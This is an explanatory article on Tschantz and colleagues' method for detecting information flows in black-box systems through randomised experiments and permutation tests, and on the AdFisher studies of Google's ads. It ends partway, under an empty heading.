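# Michael Carl Tschantz's method for testing how black-box systems use information

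## What can an outsider learn about a system that cannot be opened?

An information flow experiment is a randomised test of whether a computer system uses a particular piece of information. The experimenter can set some of the system's inputs and see some of its outputs, but cannot read its code. Michael Carl Tschantz, a computer scientist at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, developed the method with Amit Datta and Anupam Datta of Carnegie Mellon University and Jeannette Wing of Microsoft Research. They released it as a technical report in 2014 and published the finished paper, *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2015), in the proceedings of the IEEE Computer Security Foundations Symposium in Verona.

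Three of the four had already worked together on privacy policies. Companies often promise to use personal data only for certain purposes, and dblp lists Tschantz's 2012 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon on such restrictions, as well as papers on the same subject with Anupam Datta and Wing. Such promises are hard to check from outside. Anupam Datta's slides *Privacy through Accountability* quote Google's promise not to link the cookies behind its tailored ads to sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health. Google places small pieces of code on other companies' web pages. The code reports back which pages a visitor has opened, but the visitor sees only the ads. Tschantz described this arrangement in January 2016 at PrivacyCon, a conference of the US Federal Trade Commission, and added, according to the FTC's transcript (2016), that Google and other trackers do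 not share their source code.

Earlier attempts to work backwards from the ads relied heavily on intuition. Someone guessed how two users' ads might differ and then looked for that difference. Datta, Tschantz and Datta write in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) that the study closest in subject to their own was small and mostly manual, with no statistical analysis. Informal comparisons are hard to interpret because ads change all the time anyway. If a browser with its gender set to female receives different ads from one set to male, the setting may be the reason, but so may the time of day, the latest auction among advertisers, or chance. To do better, an analyst needs an exact definition of "using" the gender setting and some idea of how much of that use an outsider could establish.

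### Noninterference

Computer security already had a definition of noninterference, which goes back to Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Its first major application was in the military, where a computer that holds both secret and unclassified data should not leak the secrets to users without clearance. SRI, the research institute whose Computer Science Laboratory developed the theory, describes it using domains, which are parts of a system with different security levels. One domain does not interfere with a second if no action in the first can affect what is later visible from the second.

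The analysis divides a system's inputs into high inputs, whose influence is in question, and low inputs, which are all the rest. It also divides the outputs into high and low, where the low outputs are the ones in which an influence would show. In the military case, the high input is a secret. In the advertising case, the high input might be the gender setting in a user's Google account, the low inputs include the pages the user visits, and the low outputs are the ads.

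Let $h$ stand for a sequence of high inputs and $\ell$ for a sequence of low inputs. (They have to be sequences because an ad may depend on what a user did last week.) If the system is deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same outputs, write $q_L(h,\ell)$ for the low outputs it produces. The system has noninterference if

$$q_L(h_1,\ell)=q_L(h_2,\ell)\quad\text{for all } h_1,\ h_2 \text{ and } \ell.$$

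A system has noninterference if changing only its high inputs never changes its low outputs. Suppose a website's high input is the user's gender setting and its low output is the ad it shows. If it shows an ad for career coaching to everyone who has visited a job site and an ad for shoes to everyone else, it has noninterference, because the gender setting makes no difference. Now suppose it shows the coaching ad only to men who have visited a job site. A man and a woman who have both visited one, and differ only in the gender setting, see different ads. This is enough for interference, even though men and women who have never visited a job site still see the same shoe ad.

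Real ad systems are not deterministic, or at least do not look it from outside: reload the page and the ad may change. For these Tschantz and the co-authors use a probabilistic version. Let $Q_L(h,\ell)$ be the probability distribution over sequences of low outputs, which one gets by taking all the complete output sequences that share the same low part and adding up their probabilities. Probabilistic noninterference then requires

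$$Q_L(h_1,\ell)=Q_L(h_2,\ell)\quad\text{for all } h_1,\ h_2 \text{ and } \ell.$$

A website that shows the coaching ad to 30% of job-seeking men and 30% of job-seeking women, picked at random, passes. A particular man and a particular woman may well see different ads, but their chances were the same. If the figures are 50% and 20%, it fails. (The 2014 version labels this second definition as noninterference "from L to H", which is a slip. The formula rules out a flow from high to low, and the theorems have the direction the right way round.)

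The definition counts any shift as interference, whether it affects one ad in a million or half of them. It also does not distinguish a harmful use of gender from a harmless one, such as showing men and women different clothes. The high input is the gender setting, which Datta and colleagues treat as a surrogate for the user's gender because an experimenter can change a setting but cannot create otherwise identical men and women.

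### Between testing and monitoring

Most ways of checking for noninterference assume that the system's builder will cooperate with the analyst. The field developed around building secure military computers, and its usual tools require access to the code. These include type systems that reject leaky programs before they run, model checkers that search a program's possible behaviours, and instrumentation that tracks sensitive values as the program runs. Even some methods that don't examine the code require a copy of the program, for instance to run several times in a virtual machine with different inputs.

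Running several copies, or one copy that the analyst resets between runs, is what Tschantz and colleagues call testing. It is black-box analysis with total control. Nobody outside Google can do it to Google. The ad system remembers what has happened to it, and the analyst, who reaches it only over a network, has no way to return it to the state it was in before the last query. Monitoring is the opposite extreme: the analyst watches the outputs and touches nothing. That undersells what an outsider can do, since anybody can open a browser, change a setting and visit a page. The position in between comes down to five points:

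1. The analyst has neither the program nor a model of how it works.
2. The analyst cannot see the system's internal state or set it directly.
3. The analyst knows and controls only part of the system's surroundings, which for Google include advertisers, other websites and millions of other users.
4. The analyst can see some of the outputs, such as the ads that arrive in the analyst's own browsers.
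5. The analyst can choose some of the inputs.

The four use the term "experimenting" for work under these conditions. It differs from monitoring only in the fifth point, the power to choose some inputs. Researchers had already shown that no monitor can detect information flows, so the question is whether that power helps.

### Two impossibility theorems

An analyst who can only test a system from the outside cannot be certain how it uses information. Two theorems in the 2014 version of the paper show this, and both hold even when the system is deterministic and the analyst sees every input and output.

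Theorem 1 states that any black-box analysis that ever reports interference is unsound, meaning that it would also report interference in some system that has none. The proof constructs such a system. Suppose an analyst switches the gender setting back and forth over $k$ steps, records the ads, and concludes that the system uses gender. A machine with $k+1$ states in a row could produce the same record. At each step, whatever the input, it moves to the next state and shows the ad that the analyst recorded at that point. Once it reaches the last state, it stays there. This machine has noninterference because it ignores its inputs, but the analysis would report interference because the record is the same.

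Google is obviously not a tape recording that plays the same ads whatever users do, but its ads do change over the course of a day regardless of what anyone does. An analyst who collects ads as a woman in the morning and as a man in the afternoon may mistake a scheduled change for a response to gender.

The proof depends on the analyst's inability to reset the system. An analyst who could reset a deterministic system could run it twice from the same starting state, with the same low inputs and different high ones, and any difference in the low outputs would prove that the high inputs affect them. Without resets, all the analyst's inputs form one long sequence, and the system is never in the same circumstances twice.

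Theorem 2 shows that any black-box analysis that ever declares a system free of interference is also unsound, provided that there are at least two possible high inputs and two possible low outputs. (With only one of either, interference could not occur.) The proof takes a system that the analysis has cleared and adds a trapdoor. If the first input is the one the analyst tried, the altered system behaves like the original. On any other first input, it enters a new state permanently and gives a different output from the one the analyst saw. One of those untried inputs differs from the tried one only in its high part, so the altered system has interference that the analyst cannot detect. A reset button would help less here, because however many inputs the analyst tried, the next one might still trigger a trapdoor.

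Theorem 1 rules out certainty but not high probability. Suppose the analyst opens twenty fresh browsers one after another and declares ten of them, chosen by a random draw, to be male. All ten get the coaching ad, and none of the others do. A tape recording could produce this result only if its ten coaching ads happened to fall in the ten positions that the draw later picked, and the draw could have picked any of 184,756 sets of ten. The recording is still possible, but it is a poor explanation. The four adopted the permutation test, a statistical procedure that generalizes this reasoning.

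Randomisation helps much less with the limit set by Theorem 2. Randomising the inputs that the analyst tries cannot show what happens on inputs that nobody tries, and noise can hide a small effect even among those tried. The 2014 version therefore offers a method for detecting interference and leaves the detection of noninterference to future work. Datta and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of science that an experiment can show that an effect exists but cannot prove that none does. An auditor can therefore use the method to show that a company has broken a promise, but not to certify that it has kept one.

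### Interference as a causal effect

Researchers in medicine and agriculture use random assignment and comparison groups to find causes. Using these methods to test for interference is justified only if interference is a causal effect. The paper's central theorem shows that it is, using a definition of effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed.

Pearl's framework starts from a structural equation model, which lists variables and specifies how each gets its value. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and each has a probability distribution. Every other variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables, possibly with some randomness. The equations work in only one direction, like assignments in a programming language, and Tschantz and the co-authors write them with $:=$ instead of an equals sign.

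Here is a small invented model of online ads. The exogenous variable $P$ is the person at the keyboard.

$$G := F_G(P),\qquad B := F_B(P),\qquad A := F_A(B)$$

$G$ is the gender setting, $B$ records whether the person visits job sites, and $A$ is the ad. Suppose that 60% of men and 30% of women visit job sites, and that they and only they get the coaching ad. Someone who observes the accounts without changing their settings will find that those set to male get the ad twice as often as those set to female. But the setting has no effect on the ad, since $G$ does not appear in the equation for $A$.

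Pearl's definition of an intervention shows this. The intervention replaces the equation for $G$ with $G := \text{male}$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the new model, $M[G:=\text{male}]$, every account has the male setting no matter who owns it, and 45% of users get the coaching ad. The figure is also 45% in $M[G:=\text{female}]$. The correlation disappears because the intervention cuts the link between the person and the setting. An automated browser that follows a script does the same thing in practice, because a random draw alone determines its gender setting.

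A variable $X$ has an effect on $Y$ given $Z:=z$ if there are two values $x_1$ and $x_2$ such that $Y$ has a different probability distribution in $M[X:=x_1][Z:=z]$ than in $M[X:=x_2][Z:=z]$. In other words, when $Z$ is fixed by intervention, changing the value assigned to $X$ can change the probabilities for $Y$. Pearl calls the absence of an effect causal irrelevance.

Theorem 3 confirms that this matches the definition of probabilistic noninterference. A system $Q$ has probabilistic interference if and only if, for some sequence of low inputs $\ell$, the high inputs have an effect on the low outputs given that the low inputs are $\ell$.

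For the proof, the four describe the system as a probabilistic Moore machine, which has a finite set of states, a fixed output for each state, and a rule $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and input. They then convert this machine into a structural equation model with one set of variables for each moment in time. The next state depends on the current state and inputs, according to $\tau$, and the outputs depend on the current state. The inputs depend on the users, who are exogenous, and on all the outputs so far, since people react to what a system shows them.

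That last dependence is the awkward one, because it makes a loop: ads influence clicks and clicks influence ads. Intervening on the inputs breaks the loop, since it strikes out exactly those equations that describe the users' reactions. What remains is the machine. If the intervention sets the inputs to $i_1,\dots,i_k$, the probability that the model passes through the states $s_1,\dots,s_{k+1}$, beginning with the machine's own starting state, is

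$$\tau(s_1,i_1)(s_2)\times\tau(s_2,i_2)(s_3)\times\cdots\times\tau(s_k,i_k)(s_{k+1}),$$

where $\tau(s,i)(s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ on input $i$. The original machine assigns exactly the same probability to that path when it receives those inputs. Add up the paths that lead to the same low outputs, and the model under intervention has the same distribution over low outputs as the machine, namely $Q_L(h,\ell)$. Both definitions now ask for the same thing: two input sequences that agree in their low parts, and some sequence of low outputs that is likelier under one than under the other.

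The proof is mostly bookkeeping, and the result may seem obvious to a reader who has both definitions side by side. It has a useful corollary, which states that a test for whether two random variables are independent also serves, in an information flow experiment, as a test for noninterference. Amit Datta's doctoral thesis, *Fairness and Privacy Violations in Black-Box Personalization Systems* (2018), concludes that since randomised controlled experiments detect causal effects, they also detect flows of information through black-box systems.

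Earlier researchers had also connected information flow with causation. John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory built a security model around information flow and used it to judge noninterference and several of its variants. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, he writes that the treatment of causal factors in such a model is "very tricky", and that getting it right means counting programs among a system's inputs. Miranda Mowbray proposed a causal account of security in the early 1990s. Both used causal ideas to better define a secure system. Tschantz and colleagues keep an existing definition, noninterference, and prove that it is equivalent to the absence of an effect in Pearl's sense, which lets them use statistical methods that experimenters already have. In the abstract of the 2014 version, they claimed to prove that problems such as detecting a website's use of data "are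 ones of causal inference". In the abstract of the published 2015 paper, they put this slightly more carefully, writing that they "reduce" these problems to causal inference by proving a connection.

### The composite system

Theorem 3 requires the low inputs to stay at $\ell$ while only the high inputs vary, which is hard to ensure in practice. If the gender setting is the only high input, every other input to Google is low, including every advertiser's bids. The analyst cannot see those bids or hold them constant.

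Relabeling the bids as high inputs would mean they no longer had to stay fixed, but the experiment would then test whether ads depend on either gender or advertisers' bids, and everyone knows that they depend on bids. Another option is to shut the advertisers out during the experiment, but nobody outside Google can do that. The four instead change what counts as the system. An analyst can't control Google but can choose what to study, and can treat Google and its advertisers as one composite system. The bids are then messages between two parts of the same black box, and internal messages don't matter for the theorem. Datta and colleagues go further in their own experiments and treat the entire advertising ecosystem, apart from the user, as a single box.

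The two impossibility theorems still apply after the boundary is redrawn, because the composite system is no easier to reset than Google was. Redrawing the boundary also changes what a positive result means. Suppose Google passes each user's gender setting to an advertiser, the advertiser bids more for men, and Google shows every user the ad with the highest bid. If the bids are held fixed, switching the setting does not change the ad, so Google by itself has noninterference for the ads. If the advertiser can respond to the setting, men and women see different ads. The composite system therefore has interference even though Google's rule for picking the winner does not use gender.

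Security researchers had long known that systems that each satisfy noninterference can violate it in this way when connected. An outside investigator's experiment on Google's ads can therefore establish that the gender setting makes a difference somewhere between the user's browser and the ad that comes back, but not where. According to the FTC transcript, Tschantz told the audience at PrivacyCon that the method finds flows of information but does not explain why they occur.

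## How is an information flow experiment designed and analysed?

In a drug trial on mice, the experimental unit is the mouse, but in an experiment on Google's ads, the analyst has to choose one. Tschantz and colleagues used simulated users as their units. Each is a fresh automated Firefox browser with its own cookies and cache. They didn't use Google as a whole because there is only one Google, so there would be nothing to compare it with. Individual ads are plentiful, but they are also unsuitable because Google tracks people, so the ads that one person receives are closely related.

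The agents must start out exchangeable. Amit Datta, in *Checking Privacy Expectations on Personalized Ads and Ad Settings*, calls observations exchangeable if reordering them does not change the probability of any joint outcome. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Ten Firefox agents that start together on one computer may well influence one another and still be exchangeable, because nothing distinguishes them in advance. A Firefox agent and an Internet Explorer agent are a poor match because Google can detect the browser.

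The experimenter then assigns the treatments to agents at random. As in the earlier example of twenty browsers, this makes it very unlikely that a system replaying a fixed series of ads would show ads that happen to match the groups. Alternating the treatments gives no such protection, because the replayed ads may alternate too.

Randomisation can't correct for differences that the experimenter introduces afterwards. If a scientist handles the treated mice more than the others to give them the drug, the handling, rather than the drug, may kill them. In ad experiments the usual problem is timing. Visiting a list of car websites takes a while, and the ads may change in the meantime, so the control agents wait until the treated agents have finished, and then all of them start collecting ads together. Other conditions, such as the behaviour of other users, may vary as long as they don't vary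 systematically with the treatment. Keeping them steady reduces noise, which allows a smaller sample.

The agents do not have to be a random sample of web users, because one experiment on unrepresentative agents can show that an effect exists. A random sample would be necessary to show that the effect is common. Tschantz and his three co-authors first tried collecting ads on the Fox News website, found no effects, and moved on to the Times of India. Switching sites is legitimate if the question is whether Google ever uses a piece of information. With unrepresentative agents, however, a positive result may reflect unusual treatment of automated browsers, in which case the information flow is real but ordinary users may never experience it.

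### What the pilot experiments ruled out

Many common statistical tests are valid only if the units don't affect one another. Agents that receive ads from the same advertisers and budgets seem unlikely to meet that condition, so Tschantz and colleagues tested whether they do. In each round, a new agent visited car websites and then loaded a Times of India page up to ten times, collecting five text ads each time. In a random half of the rounds, seven more agents collected ads from the same page at the same time. Three of these had also visited the car sites, and four had idled.

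Agents running alone saw more distinct ads than agents running alongside others. Over ten rounds, the counts were 37 and 25 respectively, and a repeat gave 46 and 33. Two longer versions of twenty rounds each gave 58 and 47, and 57 and 52. The difference was statistically significant in one of the repeats, but the researchers put little weight on that. In their view, anyone who uses a test that requires there to be no cross-unit effects has to justify that assumption, and these figures make it hard to justify.

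Another pilot examined how ads change over time. Two agents simultaneously opened the breaking news page of the Chicago Tribune and reloaded it 200 times, once a minute. Each agent received certain kinds of ads for a while, then different kinds. Google may assign users to pools of ads and move them between pools, although the experiment could not confirm this. Parametric tests, which assume that the data come from a known family of probability distributions, would need a rather elaborate family to describe such behaviour. Even a good model might become outdated. According to the FTC transcript, Tschantz warned at PrivacyCon that an assumption about Google may hold at one moment but no longer hold when the experiment runs.

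### The permutation test

The permutation test does without a model of Google. It starts from a list of results, $\vec{y}$, with one entry for each of the $n$ agents and the treated agents first. The analyst chooses a test statistic $s$, such as the average number of car ads per treated agent minus the average per control agent. The test then computes

$$\mathrm{pt}(s,\vec{y})=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(n)} I\big[s(\vec{y})\le s(\pi(\vec{y}))\big],$$

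where $\Pi(n)$ is the set of all $n!$ ways to reorder the list, and $I$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The result is the fraction of reorderings that make the groups look at least as different as they actually did. If the treatment has no effect, every agent would have seen the same ads whatever the draw, so each reordering was as likely as the real one. The fraction is therefore a p-value.

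In an invented experiment with eight agents, the four treated agents see 9, 8, 7 and 3 car ads, and the four controls see 4, 2, 1 and 0. The averages are 6.75 and 1.75, a difference of 5. This difference depends only on which four agents count as treated, so the 40,320 reorderings reduce to the 70 ways of choosing four agents out of eight. The actual grouping has a treated total of 27. Swapping the treated agent who saw 3 ads with the control who saw 4 raises the total to 28. The next highest total is 26, from 9, 8, 7 and 2. So 2 of the 70 groupings give a difference at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. By the usual 5% standard, the analyst would reject the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect.

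Datta works through a real case with ten agents. The five that had visited car websites saw 132 car-related ads in total, and the five controls saw 13. There are 252 ways to split ten agents into two groups of five, and none of the others gives as large a difference, so the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. (One of the slides glosses a p-value as the likelihood that the null hypothesis is true. That is a common mistake, and a later slide has the correct definition. The calculation assumes that the treatment has no effect, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption.)

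Cross-unit effects, such as agents crowding one another out, do not invalidate the test. The null hypothesis is that the treatment makes no difference to any agent's ads. If that is true, the cross-unit effects are the same whichever agents are randomly assigned to the treatment. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that treating at least one agent changed the ads shown to that agent or another, which is enough to count as interference in the composite system.

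The difference between the groups may not match the treatment's effect on a single user, because treating one agent can change the ads another sees. Suppose a car dealer can afford 100 ads today and the agents that visited a car website get nearly all of them. The control agents then see fewer car ads than they would have if no agent had visited a car website, so the difference overstates how much a visit changes the visitor's own ads. These cross-unit effects can also hide a flow. If Google mistook ten agents sharing an internet address for a single household and showed them all car ads, the groups would look alike even though the treatment had changed every agent's ads.

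Later researchers have tested for such spillovers directly. UT News' *New method reveals how businesses can run better experiments* (2022) describes a randomisation test that uses data from a 2015 policing experiment in Medellín, Colombia. The test separates streets without extra patrols into those linked to a patrolled street and those not linked to one, to find out whether patrols affect crime nearby. An ad researcher using this approach would need to know which agents can affect which others, and agents that draw on the same advertisers' budgets may all be linked.

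### Earlier studies, recast

Several groups had already studied how Google chooses ads, mostly without a statistical test. Tschantz and colleagues asked what each study's experimental units were and what test statistic its reasoning implied.

Latanya Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) comes closest to a complete information flow experiment. Sweeney searched for first names that are characteristically black or white and found that the black names brought up more ads with the word "arrest" from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells background checks. Each search used a new browser, so the browser is the experimental unit and the name is the treatment. Sweeney tested the result with a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a table with those expected if the rows and columns were unrelated. With large samples, it approximates a permutation test. The study's weak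 point is the order of the searches, because they took a month and Sweeney did not explain how names were allocated to browsers. If most of the black names came early and the company changed its ads halfway through, the difference could be due to timing. Tschantz and his co-authors had no particular reason to suspect this and analysed the study as though Sweeney had assigned the names at random.

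In a 2012 study, Wills and Tatar gave some browsers an interest by searching for a word on a website, then recorded the percentage of later browsing sessions in which a related ad appeared on an unrelated page. They compared the percentages informally, without calculating a p-value. A permutation test can provide one, using the difference between the percentages as the test statistic. They ran the browsers for a week. Running browsers for longer doesn't add experimental units, but it can reveal behaviour that a short visit would miss. In a small trial by Tschantz and his co-authors, two browsers had to visit gender-typical websites for just over 30 hours before Google's settings page listed a gender for either.

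Wills and Tatar also reasoned from single, striking ads. While studying sensitive interests, they saw an ad titled "LGBT for Obama" on an online dictionary and found it suspicious because the page was unrelated to the subject. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare such ads are. Tschantz and colleagues searched 397,361 ads from their own experiments and found that only 30 (0.0075%) contained "gay", "lgbt", "lesbian" or "queer". By comparison, 2,028 (about 0.5%) contained "NYC" or "New York", although their server was far from New York. An ad for New York is therefore much weaker evidence of tracking, and Wills and Tatar had declined to draw a conclusion from the ones they saw.

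One can treat this as a permutation test in which most of the runs never took place. The statistic is 1 if the first result contains the rare word and 0 otherwise, so the p-value is the share of all results that contain the word. The four compare it to testing whether a bomb can destroy an island, a test that nobody runs with a control island. But no random draw decided which ads came from a user with the interest, so the p-value is only a rough guide. It would be even less informative if the analyst picked the word after noticing the ad, because almost any particular ad is rare.

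In 2010, Guha, Cheng and Francis used three browsers, two that behaved identically and one that behaved differently. They counted how often each ad's web address appeared and compared the logarithms of these counts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two browsers' values are in the same proportions and 0 when the browsers have no ads in common. If the identical pair was much more alike than a mixed pair, they concluded that the difference in behaviour had changed the ads. Using a matched pair to measure the background noise was a good idea, but three units are too few. There are only six ways to order three results, so a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. If the statistic treats the matched browsers alike, the minimum is 1/3. Reloading the page more often measures the three browsers more precisely but does not increase the number of units.

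### Which statistic works?

To compare the statistics, the four researchers ran an experiment 20 times, with ten new agents each time. Five agents chosen at random visited car websites while the other five idled, and then all ten collected ads from the Times of India. The runs produced 9,832 ads, of which 281 were distinct. The researchers then repeated the experiment with no treatment, so that any significant result would be a false alarm. The table shows how many runs were significant at the 5% level.

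| Test | What it compares | Car sites visited | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, cosine similarity | The average mix of ads in each group | 18 of 20 | 1 |
| Permutation, keyword count | The number of ads with a car-related word | 18 of 20 | 1 |
| Permutation, session percentage | The share of sessions with at least one such ad | 0 of 20 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | Individual ads with and without such a word | 20 of 20 | 12 |

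The session percentage did badly because each agent had only one session, so its value for each agent was just yes or no. In Datta's example, the treated agents saw 132 car ads and the controls saw 13, but all five treated agents and three of the five controls saw at least one. Counting agents instead of ads discards nearly all the evidence and raises the p-value from 0.004 to 0.22. The statistic would have been less coarse in Wills and Tatar's study, which had many sessions per browser. The keyword count missed two runs, one of them probably because two treated agents had collected no ads.

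The last column shows that the chi-squared test produced 12 false alarms in 20 runs, although it did best in the other columns. At the 5% level, chance alone should produce about one. This version of the test produces too many because it counts each ad as an independent observation, so it works with hundreds of observations when the experiment has only ten agents. Suppose that no agent is treated and one happens to land in a pool of car ads. Of its 50 ads, 30 are for cars, and the other nine agents get no car ads. A chi-squared test compares 30 car ads out of 250 in one group with 0 out of 250 in the other and returns a p-value below one in ten million. A permutation test on the same data returns 0.5, because the agent with the car ads was equally likely to end up in either group. Sweeney's use of the chi-squared test was safer in this respect, because no search returned more than one Instant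 Checkmate ad.

Other researchers made similar assumptions. The slides *Privacy through Accountability* list a chi-squared test by Barford and colleagues and a binomial test by Englehardt and colleagues, both of which treat ads as identically distributed. Their p-values may therefore be much too small, though their findings aren't necessarily wrong.

An analyst should not run all four tests and report only the best result, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Tschantz and his co-authors recommend choosing the statistic in a pilot study, or else reporting every test or correcting for the number of tests. They chose their own keywords from pilot studies. That works for cars, where an analyst can guess which words will matter, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't know what difference to look for.

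### AdFisher: more agents and an automatic statistic

Datta and colleagues built AdFisher to deal with this problem and the small number of agents, since their computer could run only ten at once. Ten agents are enough to detect a large increase in car ads, but they will usually miss the difference if an ad reaches 20% of one group and 10% of the other. Running another ten later adds data, but the results also reflect whatever changed between the runs.

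Tschantz and his coauthors solved the sample size problem with blocking. AdFisher runs ten agents together as a block, randomly assigns five to each treatment, and then starts the next block, up to 100 blocks in most of their experiments. The permutation test swaps labels only within a block, so it considers only assignments that the randomization could have produced. For $k$ blocks of $m$ agents, the sum runs over $(m!)^k$ reorderings instead of all $(mk)!$.

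Even ten blocks allow about $10^{24}$ groupings, which is still far too many to check, so AdFisher samples reassignments at random. The main gender experiment used a million. The sample gives only an estimate of the p-value, so Datta and colleagues report the upper end of the estimate's 99% confidence interval. If none of a million reassignments matches the observed statistic, the reported value is 0.0000053. That is the lowest value a sample of this size can give, and the true p-value may be much smaller.

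AdFisher also added machine learning to find the test statistic. It trains a classifier on the first 90% of the data to guess an agent's treatment from the ads the agent saw. By default, the classifier uses logistic regression, which gives each combination of an ad's title and web address a weight, multiplies the weights by the number of times the agent saw each ad, and adds up the results. The sign of the sum determines which group the classifier guesses. AdFisher then applies the classifier to the remaining 10% of the agents, and the test statistic is the number it classifies correctly. If the treatment has no effect, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 100 agents in the test portion, an accuracy of 59% gave a p-value of 0.053 in one experiment, and 62% gave 0.0075 in another.

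The training and test data must stay separate because, with hundreds of distinct ads, a classifier can nearly always find some that happened to go mostly to one group. Its accuracy on the training data would then be high even with no treatment. Patterns that arose by chance won't help it classify new agents, so AdFisher can search through any number of patterns in the training data and still make only one test. The analyst can also use the classifier's weights to see which ads best distinguish the groups, including ones that nobody thought to look for.

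The test can detect only the kinds of difference that the classifier can learn. Datta, Datta and colleagues, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of privacy tools using Information Flow Experiments*, measured this on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. False alarms occurred in roughly 1% to 2% of the simulations, below the 5% they allowed. When the groups had different averages, 40 samples were enough to detect fairly small effects at least 95% of the time. When the groups differed only in variance, even 340 samples detected the difference just 5% of the time, which is no better than the permitted rate of false alarms. The researchers attributed this to the linear classifier. If every control agent sees five shoe ads, while half of the treated agents see ten and the other half none, the averages are equal and logistic regression gives shoe ads a weight of about zero. A permutation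 test on the spread of the counts would find the difference easily, but only if the analyst thought to test for spread.

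## What did the experiments on Google's ads find, and who was responsible?

In May and July 2014, Datta and colleagues ran 21 experiments on Google's ads with AdFisher. Their 17,370 agents collected more than 600,000 ads from the websites of the Times of India and the Guardian. The agents never clicked on an ad, so advertisers paid no click fees, and the researchers estimated that the study cost advertisers about $400 in total.

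The experiments centred on Ad Settings, a page where Google listed the demographics and interests it had inferred for a user and let the user edit them. The researchers asked whether the ads discriminated, whether the page was open about what the ads were based on, and whether editing it gave users any real choice. They restated each question as one about cause and effect so that an experiment could answer it.

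### Discrimination, transparency and choice as causal tests

The study defined discrimination as a change in ads caused by belonging to a protected class. Transparency was harder to define because Google might show ads for something that merely correlates with an interest listed on its Ad Settings page, and it is unclear whether the page should list that too. The researchers therefore looked only for the extreme failure, which they called opacity, where browsing changes the ads but not Ad Settings.

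They split choice into two properties. Effectful choice requires only that changing a setting affects the ads in some way. A user who added an interest in cars and then received fewer car ads would still have effectful choice. Ad choice requires that removing an interest reduces the number of ads related to it.

Since an experiment cannot prove that there is no effect, most of these tests can come out only one way or not at all.

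| Property | What the experiment looks for | Possible verdicts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination | A gender setting that changes the ads | Violation or inconclusive | 1 violation, 4 inconclusive |
| Transparency | Browsing that changes the ads but not Ad Settings | Violation or inconclusive | 5 violations, 3 inconclusive |
| Effectful choice | A changed setting that changes the ads | Compliance or inconclusive | 3 compliant, 2 inconclusive |
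| Ad choice | A removed interest that changes the number of related ads | Compliance, violation or inconclusive | 1 compliant, 2 inconclusive |

One of the three compliant results for effectful choice, from a weight-loss experiment, had a p-value of 0.041. The researchers' correction for running five experiments on the same property raises it to 0.123, so only two of the three results remain statistically significant.

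### Gender and job ads

The best-known experiment used 100 blocks of ten agents in May. Half of the thousand agents set their gender to female on Ad Settings and half set it to male. All then visited the top 100 employment websites, ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa, and collected ads from the Times of India. The classifier correctly identified the gender setting of 93% of the test agents, with an adjusted p-value below 0.00005.

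The two ads that most strongly indicated that an agent was male came from a career coaching company, the Barrett Group, and promoted executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group, about 8.6% and 1.5% of the ads each group saw. The difference was spread across many agents, with 402 of the 500 male agents seeing the more common of the two ads at least once, compared with 60 of the female agents. The ads that most strongly indicated that an agent was female were for a generic job-listing service and a Toyota dealer's parts service. Some ads that didn't involve high pay were also shown more to men, including one headed "Become a Youth Counselor", which appeared 310 times to male agents and never to female ones.

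The other four gender experiments, each with another thousand agents, were inconclusive. In May, agents set a gender and collected ads without visiting job sites, and the classifier's accuracy was 48%, with a p-value of 0.77. In July, three experiments that included job sites reached accuracies of 55% on the Times of India, 57% on the Guardian, and 56% when the agents also visited the ten most popular US websites. Their unadjusted p-values were 0.20, 0.12 and 0.14, respectively.

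The May result depended heavily on one advertiser. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the number of "$200k+" ads fell from 2,170 to 48, and one of the two ads disappeared. All 48 went to male agents. The classifier picked up the pattern in training, but only 15 agents in the whole experiment saw the ad, so the 100 agents used for testing probably included one or two of them.

A test of this one ad would have been more sensitive. If the gender setting made no difference, the chance of random assignment placing all 15 of those agents in the male group was at most 1 in 32,768. Nobody planned such a test beforehand, which weakens the argument, although the ad had already stood out in the May experiment. The skew in this ad probably did persist into July. The finding covers only one company's ads, and Datta and colleagues do not claim that it generalises. Roxana Geambasu of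 Columbia University, whose group built a similar tool called XRay, told MIT Technology Review that such examples "could be rare exceptions" (*Probing the Dark Side of Google's Ad-Targeting System*, 2015).

### Rehab ads and an empty settings page

The results on substance abuse were stronger. In May, 500 agents visited the top 100 websites on the subject while another 500 idled. According to Datta and colleagues, the first group then saw ads for the Watershed, a drug and alcohol rehabilitation centre, 3,309 times, about 16% of all its ads. (The paper's counts for the individual ads add up to 3,409, so one of the figures is wrong.) The control group saw none of these ads. Yet Ad Settings listed no interests for any agent in either group.

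The researchers repeated the experiment in July, then ran it on the Guardian, then had all the agents also visit ten popular websites. Each time, the difference was significant and Watershed ads were the best indicators of the treated group.

Strictly, opacity requires that browsing has no effect on the settings, which an experiment cannot prove. This hardly matters here, because the researchers read all 500 settings pages and found them blank. The disability experiment is less clear-cut. Agents that had visited websites about disability saw two ads for mobility equipment 1,076 times, and the controls never saw them. But this time Ad Settings did change, listing interests that had no direct connection with disability. The paper counts this as a violation of transparency, although it does not fit the paper's definition of opacity. Similar experiments on mental disorders, infertility and adult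 websites were inconclusive.

The rehab ads may have come from remarketing, in which advertisers pay to show ads on other sites to people who have visited their own, rather than from Google inferring anything about addiction. The Watershed's website was among the 100 sites the agents visited. The researchers thought remarketing was the likeliest explanation, but their experiments could not confirm it. Leaving the Watershed's site off the list would have been a useful check. Whatever the reason for them, rehab ads can reveal private information to others who share the computer.

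The researchers believed that the ads broke Google's rule against remarketing based on health information. But they did not accuse Google of violating its own policies. They thought it more likely that the company had "lost control over its massive, automated advertising system".

### What changing the settings did

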